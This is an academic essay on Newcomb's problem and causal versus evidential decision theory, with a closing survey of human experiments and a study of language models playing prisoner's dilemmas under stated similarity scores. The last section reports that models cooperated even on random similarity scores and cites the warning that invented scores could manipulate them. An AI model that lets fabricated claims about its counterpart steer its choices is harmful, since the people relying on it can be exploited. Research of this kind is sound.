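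| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". So a causal player who chooses a plan in advance will bet "wrong". But if the forecast is right more than 75 percent of the time, betting "right" has the higher expected payoff once the player has taken the boxes. A causal player who decides one step at a time therefore ends up with a plan they would have rejected at the start.

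An evidential player also chooses a dominated plan. With a reliability of 0.8, taking one box and betting "right" is worth $85, more than any other plan. Ahmed wanted to show that a common complaint against one-boxers, "you could have done better", also applies to causal players.

Neal's objection concerns a causal player choosing between the two plans that end in a bet on "wrong". If the player expects the predictor to forecast one box, taking both is better. But leaning towards both makes the predictor more likely to forecast both, and then taking one is better. Neal imagines a player who can press a button to switch between "1" and "2" until a hidden clock stops. The player keeps switching, and the final choice depends on exactly when the last press comes, which a stray thought or an uncomfortable chair could change.

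So the player in effect chooses at random, without having decided to. Forbidding this would mean forbidding causal reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of the example. A predictor who merely sorts people into types couldn't be right about such a player even 80 percent of the time. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts could make the problem possible. This difficulty doesn't arise in the standard Newcomb problem, because causal players settle on taking both boxes.

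If the predictor works by simulating the player, the player may be the simulated copy. Neal finds that causal reasoning then supports taking one box and betting "right". This plan is ratifiable and worth close to $125, and no other stable plan is worth more. Evidential players choose it too. But Neal doubts that any simulation could be accurate enough to follow a player who keeps changing their mind.

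Neal asks whether the same argument would rule out the Adversarial Offer but leaves the question open. One reason to think it wouldn't is that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance, and the rock, paper, scissors program does that even against people who benefit from being unpredictable. Another is that a program with a fixed rule for ties doesn't waver.

Thinking they might be a simulation also wouldn't help a causal player here, although it does with Newcomb insurance. Suppose the player expects their other self, whether real or simulated, to buy nothing. If the player is real, both boxes are full and buying one gains $2. If the player is simulated, buying one costs the real player nothing, because the real player won't buy. So the player has a causal reason to buy, and refusing is still not stable.

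### Schemes against evidential players

Evidential players are safe from the Adversarial Offer, but a predictor can take money from them in other ways. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a program that has become rich on the stock market and may soon face a scandal. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and predicts how the program will respond to a demand for $100 million. She sends the demand only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that the program will refuse. The program knows her rule.

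Suppose the scandal would cost $1 billion. Once the demand has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An evidential program therefore pays, because it expects to lose $100 million by paying and $1 billion by refusing. A causal program refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

If the chance of a scandal is 10 percent, programs that refuse lose $100 million on average, all of it from scandals. Programs that pay have just as many scandals, and they also pay the researcher $100 million in the other 90 percent of cases, so they lose $190 million on average. Knowing its own inclinations doesn't help the program much, because if the researcher predicts perfectly, her rule ensures that the program never refuses unless there is a scandal, whatever led it to refuse.

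In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember on the second day whether she has already been awake. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant in which an evidential Beauty accepts bets that together guarantee a loss, whether she thinks on waking that the probability of heads is one half or one third. The argument assumes that her choice on one occasion is evidence about her choice on another, even if her information on the two occasions is different, as long as it is symmetrical. An evidential theorist could deny this, but she already relies on evidence of this kind if she cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin whose shoes are a different colour from hers.

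Evidential players can also disagree with their earlier selves. Before seeing a forecast, they would pay to be bound to take one box, but they take both if the predictor shows them the forecast before they choose.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another series of choices in which evidential players predictably do worse than causal ones, and concludes that average winnings in Newcomb's problem prove little, since for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each. This answers "Why ain't you rich?" well, but it is less reassuring about the seller and the blackmailer, who both take money from players who could have kept it by doing nothing.

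### What carries over to the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody adjusts the payoffs to a forecast of the players' choices, not even the prosecutor who sets them. Someone may still be able to take advantage of the players, even if the dilemma is "unexploitable" in Pettit's sense.

A causal Alice is nevertheless safe in ways she isn't with the seller. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, she gets at least $1 by defecting. Sue gains nothing by foreseeing this, since a selfish Sue who reasons causally would defect anyway. Alice's choice is also stable. The surer she is that she will defect, the less she expects to win against a Sue who thinks like her, but defecting remains the better move. The day before the game, she would already want to defect, so she wouldn't pay anyone to stop her.

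Suppose an outsider charges Alice $2 for a place in the game opposite her twin. If Alice follows causal decision theory, she expects both of them to defect, so she values the place at $1 and declines. Thinking longer won't change her mind, whereas thinking longer about the seller's boxes would only make her want a different box.

If Alice reasons evidentially and puts the reliability at 0.9, she values the same place at $2.70, so she pays the $2. If her partner really is that similar, she gains $0.70 on average. But if the outsider has seated her opposite an impostor who always defects, she loses the whole $2. The outsider can't change the game's payoffs but can choose her partner, which may be just as profitable. Alice couldn't use a coin or a commitment to find out which kind of partner she has.

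A coin could even make things worse for her. It protects a buyer from the seller because, as in rock, paper, scissors, their interests are opposed, so being predictable costs the buyer money. But two evidential twins benefit from being predictable. They get $3 each if they both cooperate, but if each tosses her own coin, their moves are no longer linked and they average $2.25 each.

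## Adding an observer who does not influence the choice

The outsider who seats Alice opposite an impostor affects her payoff. A psychologist might instead only watch her through a one-way window and write down the move he expects her to make. This forecast could give Alice a reason to choose differently, depending on whether it affects her payoff and whether she hears it before she chooses.

### Four kinds of observer

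Suppose the psychologist is right 90 percent of the time, whichever move Alice makes, and the payoffs are Lewis's million and thousand.

| | Alice doesn't hear the forecast | Alice hears the forecast before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast affects no payoff | Her decision is the same as without the observer | Her decision can change if the forecast tells her something about Sue |
| The forecast decides whether she gets the million | Newcomb's problem: the two theories conflict | She knows whether she will get the million, and both theories recommend defecting |

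If the psychologist keeps his notes to himself and Sue is a stranger whose move has no link with Alice's, Alice should defect under either theory. For example, if she thinks Sue is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she expects $500,000 from cooperating and $501,000 from defecting. The psychologist's 90 percent doesn't enter the calculation, because q is the probability that Sue's move matches Alice's. Using 90 percent as q would wrongly give $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting.

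Lewis makes this point while removing the forecast from Newcomb's story. He writes that it makes no difference to his decision whether anyone, "perhaps some bystander", forms beliefs about what he will do. He assumes the bystander can't affect what he gets. But if the psychologist might tell Alice's future partners how she behaved, she has an ordinary reason to behave well.

Now suppose the psychologist sends his notes to a bank, which pays Alice the million if he wrote "cooperate", so Sue no longer matters. This makes the psychologist a predictor, even if he doesn't know what the bank does with his notes. An evidential Alice now expects $900,000 from cooperating and $101,000 from defecting, so she cooperates, while a causal Alice defects. If the bank shows Alice the notes before she chooses, she knows whether the million is coming and gains $1,000 by defecting in either case, so the conflict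 disappears.

A forecast that affects no payoff can still matter if Alice hears it. Suppose Alice and Sue grew up together and as a result are either both inclined to cooperate or both inclined to defect. Alice thinks these are equally likely. Each woman acts on the shared inclination with probability 0.95, independently of the other, so their moves match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If Alice follows evidential decision theory, she cooperates, because she expects $905,000 from cooperating and $96,000 from defecting.

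The psychologist then works out the inclination and tells Alice what it is. If the inclination is to cooperate, Sue will cooperate with probability 0.95 whatever Alice does, so Alice expects $950,000 from cooperating and $951,000 from defecting. If the inclination is to defect, the figures are $50,000 and $51,000, so she defects in either case. The psychologist's report leaves the payoffs unchanged but screens off Alice's choice from Sue's, which means that Alice's choice no longer gives her any evidence about what Sue will do.

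### The friend who can see into the box

In 1974 the philosopher George Schlesinger used an observer to argue for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Cavalcanti (2009) summarises the argument in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*. A well-wisher can see what is in the closed box and wants the player to get as much money as possible. Whether the box holds the million or is empty, the well-wisher advises taking both boxes. It seems foolish to go against the advice of a friend who knows more.

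In Gardner's column the same year, Nozick used a similar observer for a different purpose, though this one gives no advice. A physicist, Mohan Kalelkar, had suggested that the second box might be neither full nor empty until someone opened it, as in some accounts of quantum mechanics. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the box was transparent and that someone had been staring into it for a week. That would settle the contents, but the player's problem did not seem significantly different to him.

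The philosopher Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds the argument from the friend persuasive and states the principle behind it. If a person would prefer A to B given each possible answer to a question, they should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. Here the question is what the box contains.

An evidential player violates this principle. Suppose 1,000 people face a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, and half of them take one box:

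| | The million is there | The box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people take one box | 450 get $1,000,000 | 50 get $0 | $900,000 |
| 500 people take both | 50 get $1,001,000 | 450 get $1,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each column, but one-boxers do better on average, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Schwarz accepts that the principle fails if "prefer" means "would be happier to learn", but he thinks this only shows that the best news and the best choice are different things.

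Ahmed argues that the principle is wrong about choices too. In his example, a soldier can buy armour for tomorrow's battle or spend the money on drink. The armour makes survival much more likely, so the soldier should buy it. But suppose a time traveller first reveals whether the soldier will survive. A soldier who is going to die anyway might as well drink, and a soldier who is going to survive doesn't need armour. Drink seems better whatever the time traveller reveals, though armour is better for a soldier who doesn't know.

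Schwarz doesn't share this intuition. A soldier who hears that they will die, and who then decides against armour, should expect to die from a blow that armour would have stopped, and so can hardly be content with the decision. Schwarz suspects that people will divide over the soldier as they divide over Newcomb's boxes, in which case the example doesn't advance the debate. The example also differs from Newcomb's problem in that buying armour influences whether the soldier survives. A principle restricted to facts that the choice can't influence would exclude the soldier's case and still apply to the friend at the box.

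In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells support two-boxing on related grounds. They argue that the usual causal dominance principle has counterexamples, and replace it with one that links rational choice to getting the most actual value. A friend who knew all the relevant facts would know which option has the most actual value. In Newcomb's problem the player knows this too, even without knowing what is in the opaque box.

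### Whether the friend has to speak

Cavalcanti has two replies to Schlesinger. First, the advice would be the same whatever the box contained, so the player learns nothing new from hearing it. Second, if information about the forecast did reach the player, the problem couldn't exist. The player could do the opposite of what was predicted, a rule even a simple program can follow, so the predictor couldn't be reliable.

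The second reply is right about a friend who reveals what is in the box. Schlesinger's friend only recommends taking both boxes, and the player can't work out the forecast from that. The reply is even weaker against a friend who can see into the box but has no way to signal. She gives the player no information, so the predictor can be as accurate as before, and the player still knows that she hopes they will take both boxes.

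The first reply is also true, but the two-boxers' argument doesn't depend on the advice telling the player anything new. They think the player should do what a better-informed person with the same aims would want. Because the advice is predictable, the player can follow it without hearing it.

An evidential theorist has a better answer. Before the friend looks, she hopes the player will take one box, since she would then expect the player to leave with $900,000 instead of $101,000. After she looks, she can't learn anything more about the million from the player's choice, and she cares only about the extra $1,000. The player hasn't looked, so an evidential player goes by the friend's earlier hopes. A causal theorist will find it strange to go by hopes that the friend is certain to give up as soon as she knows more. The two sides disagree about this for the same reason they disagree about the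 boxes, so adding the friend makes the causal argument more vivid but doesn't give an evidential theorist a new reason to accept it.

One of Cavalcanti's variants separates the predictable part of the friend's advice from the rest. Alice can take one of a million closed boxes and can also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor forecasts that she will leave the open box, it puts $1,000,000 in the closed box it expects her to pick. Otherwise it puts the money in a randomly chosen closed box. A friend who sees the money in box 3679 would advise taking that box and the open one. Alice can foresee the advice to take the open box, which is worth $1,000 to her, but not the number of the closed box, which is worth $1,000,000.

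A causal Alice gives any closed box a one-in-a-million chance of holding the money, so she values it at $1. She therefore takes the open box as well and expects $1,001 in total. With a nearly perfect predictor, an evidential Alice expects almost $1,000,000 from a closed box alone. The predictable part of the friend's advice still favours the causal choice, but following only that part is a poor substitute for having the friend there.

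Cavalcanti also describes a case in which no such friend could exist. Alice can accept $1,000 or play a game with entangled particles, which pays $1,000,000 if her average score is above a certain limit. Quantum mechanics allows an average of up to 2√2, about 2.83. A causal player who thinks hidden facts determined the results in advance, and that her choices can't influence those facts, calculates an average of at most 2, so she takes the $1,000. But nobody could inspect the hidden facts beforehand, because anyone who knew them could send signals faster than light. A causal theorist can still say the facts are fixed, but can't appeal to the advice of someone who had seen them.

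In a prisoner's dilemma, the friend's advice also depends on whom the friend wants to help. A friend of Alice's who has seen Sue's move would advise Alice to defect, and a friend of Sue's who has seen Alice's move would give Sue the same advice. If both follow it, each gets $1,000. Someone who wished them both well would tell Alice to cooperate, because her cooperation costs her $1,000 and brings Sue $1,000,000. This is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem because nobody minds whether the predictor keeps its money.

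### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If the observer announces the forecast, it has to remain true after Alice has heard it. Let f(*a*) be the move that Alice makes after hearing the announcement *a*. The announcement is true when f(*a*) = *a*, and mathematicians call such an *a* a fixed point of f. With two moves, there are four ways for Alice to respond:

| Alice's pattern | After hearing "cooperate" | After hearing "defect" | Announcements that come true |
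|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | "Cooperate" |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | "Defect" |
| Comply | Cooperates | Defects | Either |
| Do the opposite | Defects | Cooperates | Neither |

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the last two patterns. If a player would always do the opposite of a forecast they heard, the forecaster can be accurate only if the player doesn't hear it. If a player complies with whatever forecast they hear, the forecaster can control what the player does by choosing which forecast to announce. Either forecast would be accurate, so a perfect record with compliant players doesn't show that the forecaster has discovered anything about them.

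An observer who announces a probability can be right about some contrary players. Suppose the observer announces a probability *p* that Alice will cooperate, and she then cooperates with probability 1 − *p*. An announcement of 50 percent is correct. At least one announcement is correct whenever Alice's probability of cooperating changes continuously with *p*. At *p* = 0 her probability can't be below *p*, and at *p* = 1 it can't be above *p*, so the two must be equal for some *p*. But if she cooperates for certain after hearing any figure below 50 percent, and defects for certain after hearing 50 percent or more, every announcement is wrong.

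Self-interest limits what a forecaster can achieve in a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Sue both hear "you will both cooperate" and believe it, each gains by defecting, so the prediction turns out false, whereas "you will both defect" comes true. A forecaster has more influence when the players want to match each other. If two drivers have to agree on a side of the road, either "left" or "right" will come true once announced, so the forecaster can choose which side they use.

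Demski and Garrabrant point out that the player also has some control, because they decide how to respond to each announcement. The best pattern of responses can include one that looks like a mistake when the player has to make it. In one of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

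If Alice's card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half, and she loses only 25 cents each time. Because the observer's forecast sets her payoff, Alice does better by always hiding her card, even when it is low and showing it would save her 25 cents.

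### Transparent boxes

The same patterns appear if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor tries to put in the million if and only if the player will take one box, and the player sees whether the million is there before choosing.

| The player's pattern | Outcomes that make the forecast correct | What the player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever is there | Full | $1,000,000 |
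| Take both whatever is there | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | Full or empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | None | The predictor is always wrong |

Because of the last row, no predictor could follow this rule for every possible player, as Arbital's online reference article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes. A different rule removes the difficulty. The predictor fills the box if and only if the player would take one box after seeing it full. A player with the last pattern then finds an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing. A player with the third pattern gets the million, so the predictor no longer has a choice of outcomes.

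A player who sees that the box is full can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or that box alone for $1,000,000. The choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so evidential and causal players alike take both boxes. An accurate predictor foresees this, so these players find the box empty and leave with $1,000. Arbital describes some people as indignant at seeing an empty box, because they are sure they would have left the thousand behind if it had been full. The predictor's record suggests that they would probably have taken it.

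Arbital compares the problem to Derek Parfit's story about a hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. But if the driver can tell that he would refuse to pay then, she leaves him in the desert.

People who defend taking one box when they can't see inside may not want to defend it when they can. A player who then leaves the $1,000 behind gives up money they can see for the sake of a forecast they already know. The best argument for doing so is that people with this policy end up richer, but causal theorists had rejected that argument even for opaque boxes. Evidential theorists reject it here too, because they judge an act by what it would reveal given everything they have seen.

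### Paying a friend to keep quiet

If the predictor is 90 percent reliable, an evidential player facing an opaque box expects $900,000, but a friend who reveals the contents can sharply lower that expectation. Suppose the friend is about to tell Alice what is in the box, but will keep quiet for a fee. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. It tried to foresee everything Alice would do, including whether she would pay, and its forecast of her final choice is right 90 percent of the time whether she pays or not.

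- If Alice pays, she will take one box and expects $900,000 minus the fee.
- If she doesn't pay, she will hear what is in the box and take both. Taking both is evidence that the predictor left the box empty, so she expects $101,000.

An evidential Alice would therefore pay up to $799,000 for the friend's silence. The payment doesn't change what is in the box, so whatever it contains, she ends up with less than if she had listened and taken both boxes, because she loses the fee and leaves the $1,000 behind. A causal Alice takes both boxes with or without the report, so she wouldn't pay anything to hear it or to avoid it.

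In most decisions, free information can't make people worse off on average, because they can ignore it. An evidential Alice can't rely on ignoring the report, because she can foresee that once she knows what is in the box, she will prefer to take both.

The result depends on whether the predictor took the friend into account. Suppose it forecast what Alice would do on her own, and the friend then turned up unexpectedly. Alice was going to take one box, so the million is there with probability 0.9. If she hears the report and takes both boxes, she expects $901,000, compared with $900,000 without the report, so even an evidential player should let the friend speak.

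David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with his verdict but think Newcomb's problem doesn't establish it, since other theories, including functional decision theory, also recommend taking one box. Paying the friend to stay silent is a better example of what Lewis had in mind. Someone whose policy was to take one box even after seeing the million would have no reason to pay. An evidential Alice pays because she knows she would change her mind if she heard the truth.

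### What the predictor knows that the player doesn't

A report from the friend tells Alice something that only the predictor knew before. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) works out how much the difference between her knowledge and the predictor's matters. He separates the part of a player that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so that Alice can be unsure what she will do. (Levi and Spohn would object to this.) The predictor starts from Alice's prior probabilities and knows everything she knows, and perhaps more. It uses this to calculate a probability ω that she will take one box, and puts in the million with probability ω.

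Alice doesn't know ω. Let *p* be her own probability that she will take one box, which is also the average of the values she thinks ω might have, and let σ² be the variance of those values. Given ω, her choice and the contents of the box are independent, so the probability that she takes one box and finds the million is the average of ω², or *p*² + σ². Dividing by *p* gives the first line below, and a similar calculation gives the second:

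P(million | one box) = *p* + σ²/*p*

P(million | both boxes) = *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*)

The difference between them is

σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

This equals the gap q₁ + q₂ − 1. For an evidential player, taking one box is at least as good as taking both when the gap is at least 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. The denominator, *p*(1 − *p*), measures Alice's uncertainty about her own choice, so the gap is the share of this uncertainty that the predictor's extra information removes.

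If Alice thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, the results are:

| Possible values of ω, equally likely | Gap | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0004 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.01 | $505,000 | $496,000 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.36 | $680,000 | $321,000 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

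In the first row, the predictor knows no more about Alice's decision than she does, and she should take both boxes under either theory. The same holds if a friend tells her the value of ω, because she can then learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice. In the last row, the predictor is certain of a choice that Alice still regards as open.

A predictor can be confident without knowing more than the player. If Alice is 99.9 percent sure that she will take one box, and the predictor always agrees with her, the gap is zero and she does better by taking both. Taking one box is better only if the predictor has much less doubt than Alice about what she will do.

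Real predictors and players usually each know something the other doesn't. The predictor might have a brain scan and records of thousands of other people, while Alice knows what she is thinking. Hoang expects that taking one box will still look better the more the predictor knows, but he leaves this unproved.

He also shows that a predictor can cause trouble without knowing more than the player. In this case the predictor, rather than the player, does the opposite of what it expects. Suppose Alice may take one of three closed boxes. The predictor knows the probability she gives to choosing each box, and puts the money in the first one to which she gives a probability of one third or less. Alice can work out which box this is, yet by her own estimate she will probably pick a different one. If her probability of choosing that box rises above one third, the predictor puts the money in another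 box.

The formula for the gap also applies to a prisoner's dilemma between strangers, even though Sue knows nothing about Alice. In Neal's example, Alice regards every value of *f*, the share of people like her and Sue who cooperate, as equally likely. Then *f* has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, and putting it in place of ω gives a gap of (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. This gives q = 2/3, as Neal's method did. It is enough that *f* bears on both moves and that Alice is unsure of it, so neither the women nor an observer has to know its value.

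## Comparing the analysis with what people and language models choose

If a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, people who take one box should also cooperate with a player they consider an equally reliable replica, and people who take both boxes should defect. Researchers have asked people about the boxes since the 1970s and now give both problems to language models. The answers can show whether people or models reason as Lewis's argument implies. They are weaker evidence about which choice is rational, since a majority can be wrong.

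### Votes on Newcomb's boxes

Nozick went through the first 148 letters that readers sent to Gardner about Newcomb's problem. Eighty-nine readers would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four thought the predictor couldn't exist, and five suggested ways of cheating. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a larger count, in which 483 of 652 readers chose one box.

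These readers chose to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side. Also, not everyone who chose two boxes did so for causal reasons. Isaac Asimov would have taken both as a gesture in favour of free will, although he expected the second box to be empty. Other readers did reason causally. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor was going to examine them after they had started thinking about the problem, and would take both if it had already made its forecast.

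Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled experiment on Newcomb's problem in 1979. Seventeen of their 19 participants took one box, but some may have thought their choice could affect the earlier forecast. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule this out in 1992 by making the predictor a computer program that worked from a database. Twenty-six of their 40 participants still took one box.

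Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 31 percent accepted or leaned towards taking one box, and about 40 percent accepted or leaned towards taking both. The rest were undecided, didn't know the problem or held some other view.

### Cooperating while the other's move is unknown

Shafir and Tversky also had people play prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes telling them the other player's move and sometimes not. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), they report that many participants defected when they knew the other player's move, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

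This breaks the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is also behind the argument from the friend who can see into the box. Under this principle, someone who would make the same choice whether or not a fact is true should also make that choice without knowing the fact. A causal player obeys the principle by always defecting. An evidential player who thinks the other player is similar enough cooperates while the other's move is unknown and defects once it is known, as these participants did.

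Shafir and Tversky explain the pattern as a failure to think through each possibility. They also suggest that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", a term Hammond (2008) adopts in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. People who think this way act as if they held a magical belief, such as that picturing a six will make a die land on six, without really holding it. Shafir and Tversky also apply the idea to Newcomb's problem, because they think there is no reason to take one box if the choice can't influence the contents.

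An evidential theorist would say that this description assumes the causal view. The experiment can't settle that dispute, but it does make simple kindness a poor explanation, since kind players should be at least as willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated as with someone whose choice they don't know. It is harder to tell whether people were treating their own choice as evidence of the other player's or just hadn't thought the game through. Varying how alike the players seem would help, because similarity should matter much more to people who reason evidentially than to people who haven't thought the game through.

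Hammond asks whether a population could benefit from quasi-magical thinking. Suppose cooperating costs $1, and everyone receives $3 multiplied by the share of people who cooperate. Defecting dominates in a large population, and if everyone defects, they all get nothing. But suppose some people act as though others like them will follow their example. If they make up more than a third of the population, they will cooperate because they expect to receive more than the $1 it costs them. The others still defect and end up with $1 more than the cooperators. Hammond calls such cooperation "rational folly".

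### How the wording changes the answer

Two online experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* show how easily people's answers to Newcomb's problem can change. Participants imagined a game show host offering them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already predicted whether they will take it. If it predicted that they would refuse, it has paid $1 million into their bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking only one box.

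In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the money. In the second, only 31 of 92 did. The researchers had made three changes:

- They added a sentence saying that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects before the show.
- They tested participants' understanding with four questions instead of two. The original two covered only cases in which the machine was right, while the new set also covered cases in which it was wrong.
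- They recruited participants through a different website.

Because all three changed at once, we can't tell from the experiments which one mattered. The researchers suspect it was the questions, since Shafir and Tversky had used a similar description of the predictor and most of their participants still took one box. Thinking about a wrong prediction may remind people that the money is either in the account or not. The researchers also suspect that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, even if they wouldn't say they believe in one.

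The researchers also excluded more than 70 percent of participants from each sample for failing attention checks or misunderstanding one of the stories. The results therefore describe careful readers, who may not choose as other people do.

The second experiment weakens the argument that evidential decision theory must be right because most people naturally take one box. But a majority that depends on the wording doesn't support causal decision theory any better. People who take one box also may not be reasoning evidentially. The philosopher Dilip Ninan points out that anyone might reasonably think there is a small chance that their choice affects the money. As in Weber's model, even a very small chance would give a causal theorist a reason to take one box.

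People who take both boxes don't seem to share the causal theorists' reasons either. A causal theorist would take the $1,000 but would be happier to learn that they had refused it. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next day, unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the money preferred to learn that they had taken it. Few showed any sign of distinguishing good news from a good choice, though some may just have wanted their two answers to agree.

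Hammond suggests another wording that might change people's answers. The player takes the $1,000 from the transparent box and may then stake it on a bet that the opaque box contains $1 million. The predictor has put the million there only if it foresaw the bet. The possible winnings are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but in this version giving up the $1,000 looks like a bet at odds of a thousand to one, which Hammond finds quite tempting.

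*Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak, 2005) argues that no survey of this kind could reveal anything about rationality. Slezak thinks the problem is really a prisoner's dilemma against oneself, with the predictor acting as a mirror. To choose, the player has to work out a prediction that depends on that same choice, so there is no right answer, just as Escher's endless staircases can't be built. This may be a fair objection to a predictor with supernatural powers, but the two theories also disagree about predictors that are only slightly better than chance.

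### Language models that know how similar the other player is

Shafir and Tversky's experiment left open how much similarity matters, and Kundu and colleagues tested this on nine language models in August 2026. Each model played a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and was told to maximise its own points. The researchers also told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage, and that the other agent could see this too. They defined similarity as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each step.

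| Models | Similarity not mentioned | As similarity rises from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defect | Go from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reach at 60–80 percent |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates most often at 80 percent (70 percent of the time), then falls back to zero |
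| GPT-4o | Chooses at random | Cooperates only slightly more often |

The six models in the first row choose much as an evidential player would. To check whether these models were being kind, the researchers had another model look for 17 kinds of justification in their written reasoning. Maximising their own points was an important justification for all the models, and concern for the players' combined points was mostly absent. Reasoning like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as similarity rose.

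Written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what produced an answer, but the models also responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference, which is the right response because the threshold depends only on the payoffs' ratios. Increasing the benefit of the other player's cooperation by 3 points lowered the threshold in the researchers' theory of similarity equilibria from 50 to 20 percent. With a benefit at least this large, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 percent.

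The range of 60 to 80 percent is harder to interpret, because the models took the figure to mean different things. At 60 percent, some models reasoned that the other player would make the same choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise defect. Cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so they should cooperate. A few reasoned that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. Cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so they should defect. The threshold for cooperating is 50 percent on the first reading and 75 percent on the second. With more time to reason, Gemini switched sharply at 50 percent.

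Claude Haiku's reasoning helps explain its odd pattern. In one answer at 80 percent, it used the second reading, found that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. At 100 percent, it reasoned that both players would recognise defecting as the dominant move, so both would defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued the same way. Both models accepted that the moves would match but didn't treat this as a reason to cooperate. A causal theorist makes the same reply to the symmetry argument.

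### When the similarity means nothing

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other player will choose in this game. Kundu and colleagues therefore told the models that the score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire or a set of Newcomb-like problems. In two versions, they said it came from die rolls or coin tosses.

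The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores came from dice or coins. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored random scores, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

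The wording of the similarity score also affected the models' choices. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, instead of the percentage by which they were alike, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku always defected. An evidential player should make the same choice whether the prompt says "90 percent similar" or "10 percent different".

In another test, the researchers calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to several benchmarks and then had the models play each other. The payoff was 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. When the scores measured how often the models agreed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, they were low and the average payoff was only 1.02. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, the scores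 were higher and the average payoff was 1.62.

Two players can both gain by overestimating how alike they are, as long as both cooperate, so higher payoffs aren't evidence that the models' own judgements were more accurate. A player who always defects would do even better against them, like the impostors who posed as Alice's twins. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use invented similarity scores to manipulate models in the same way.

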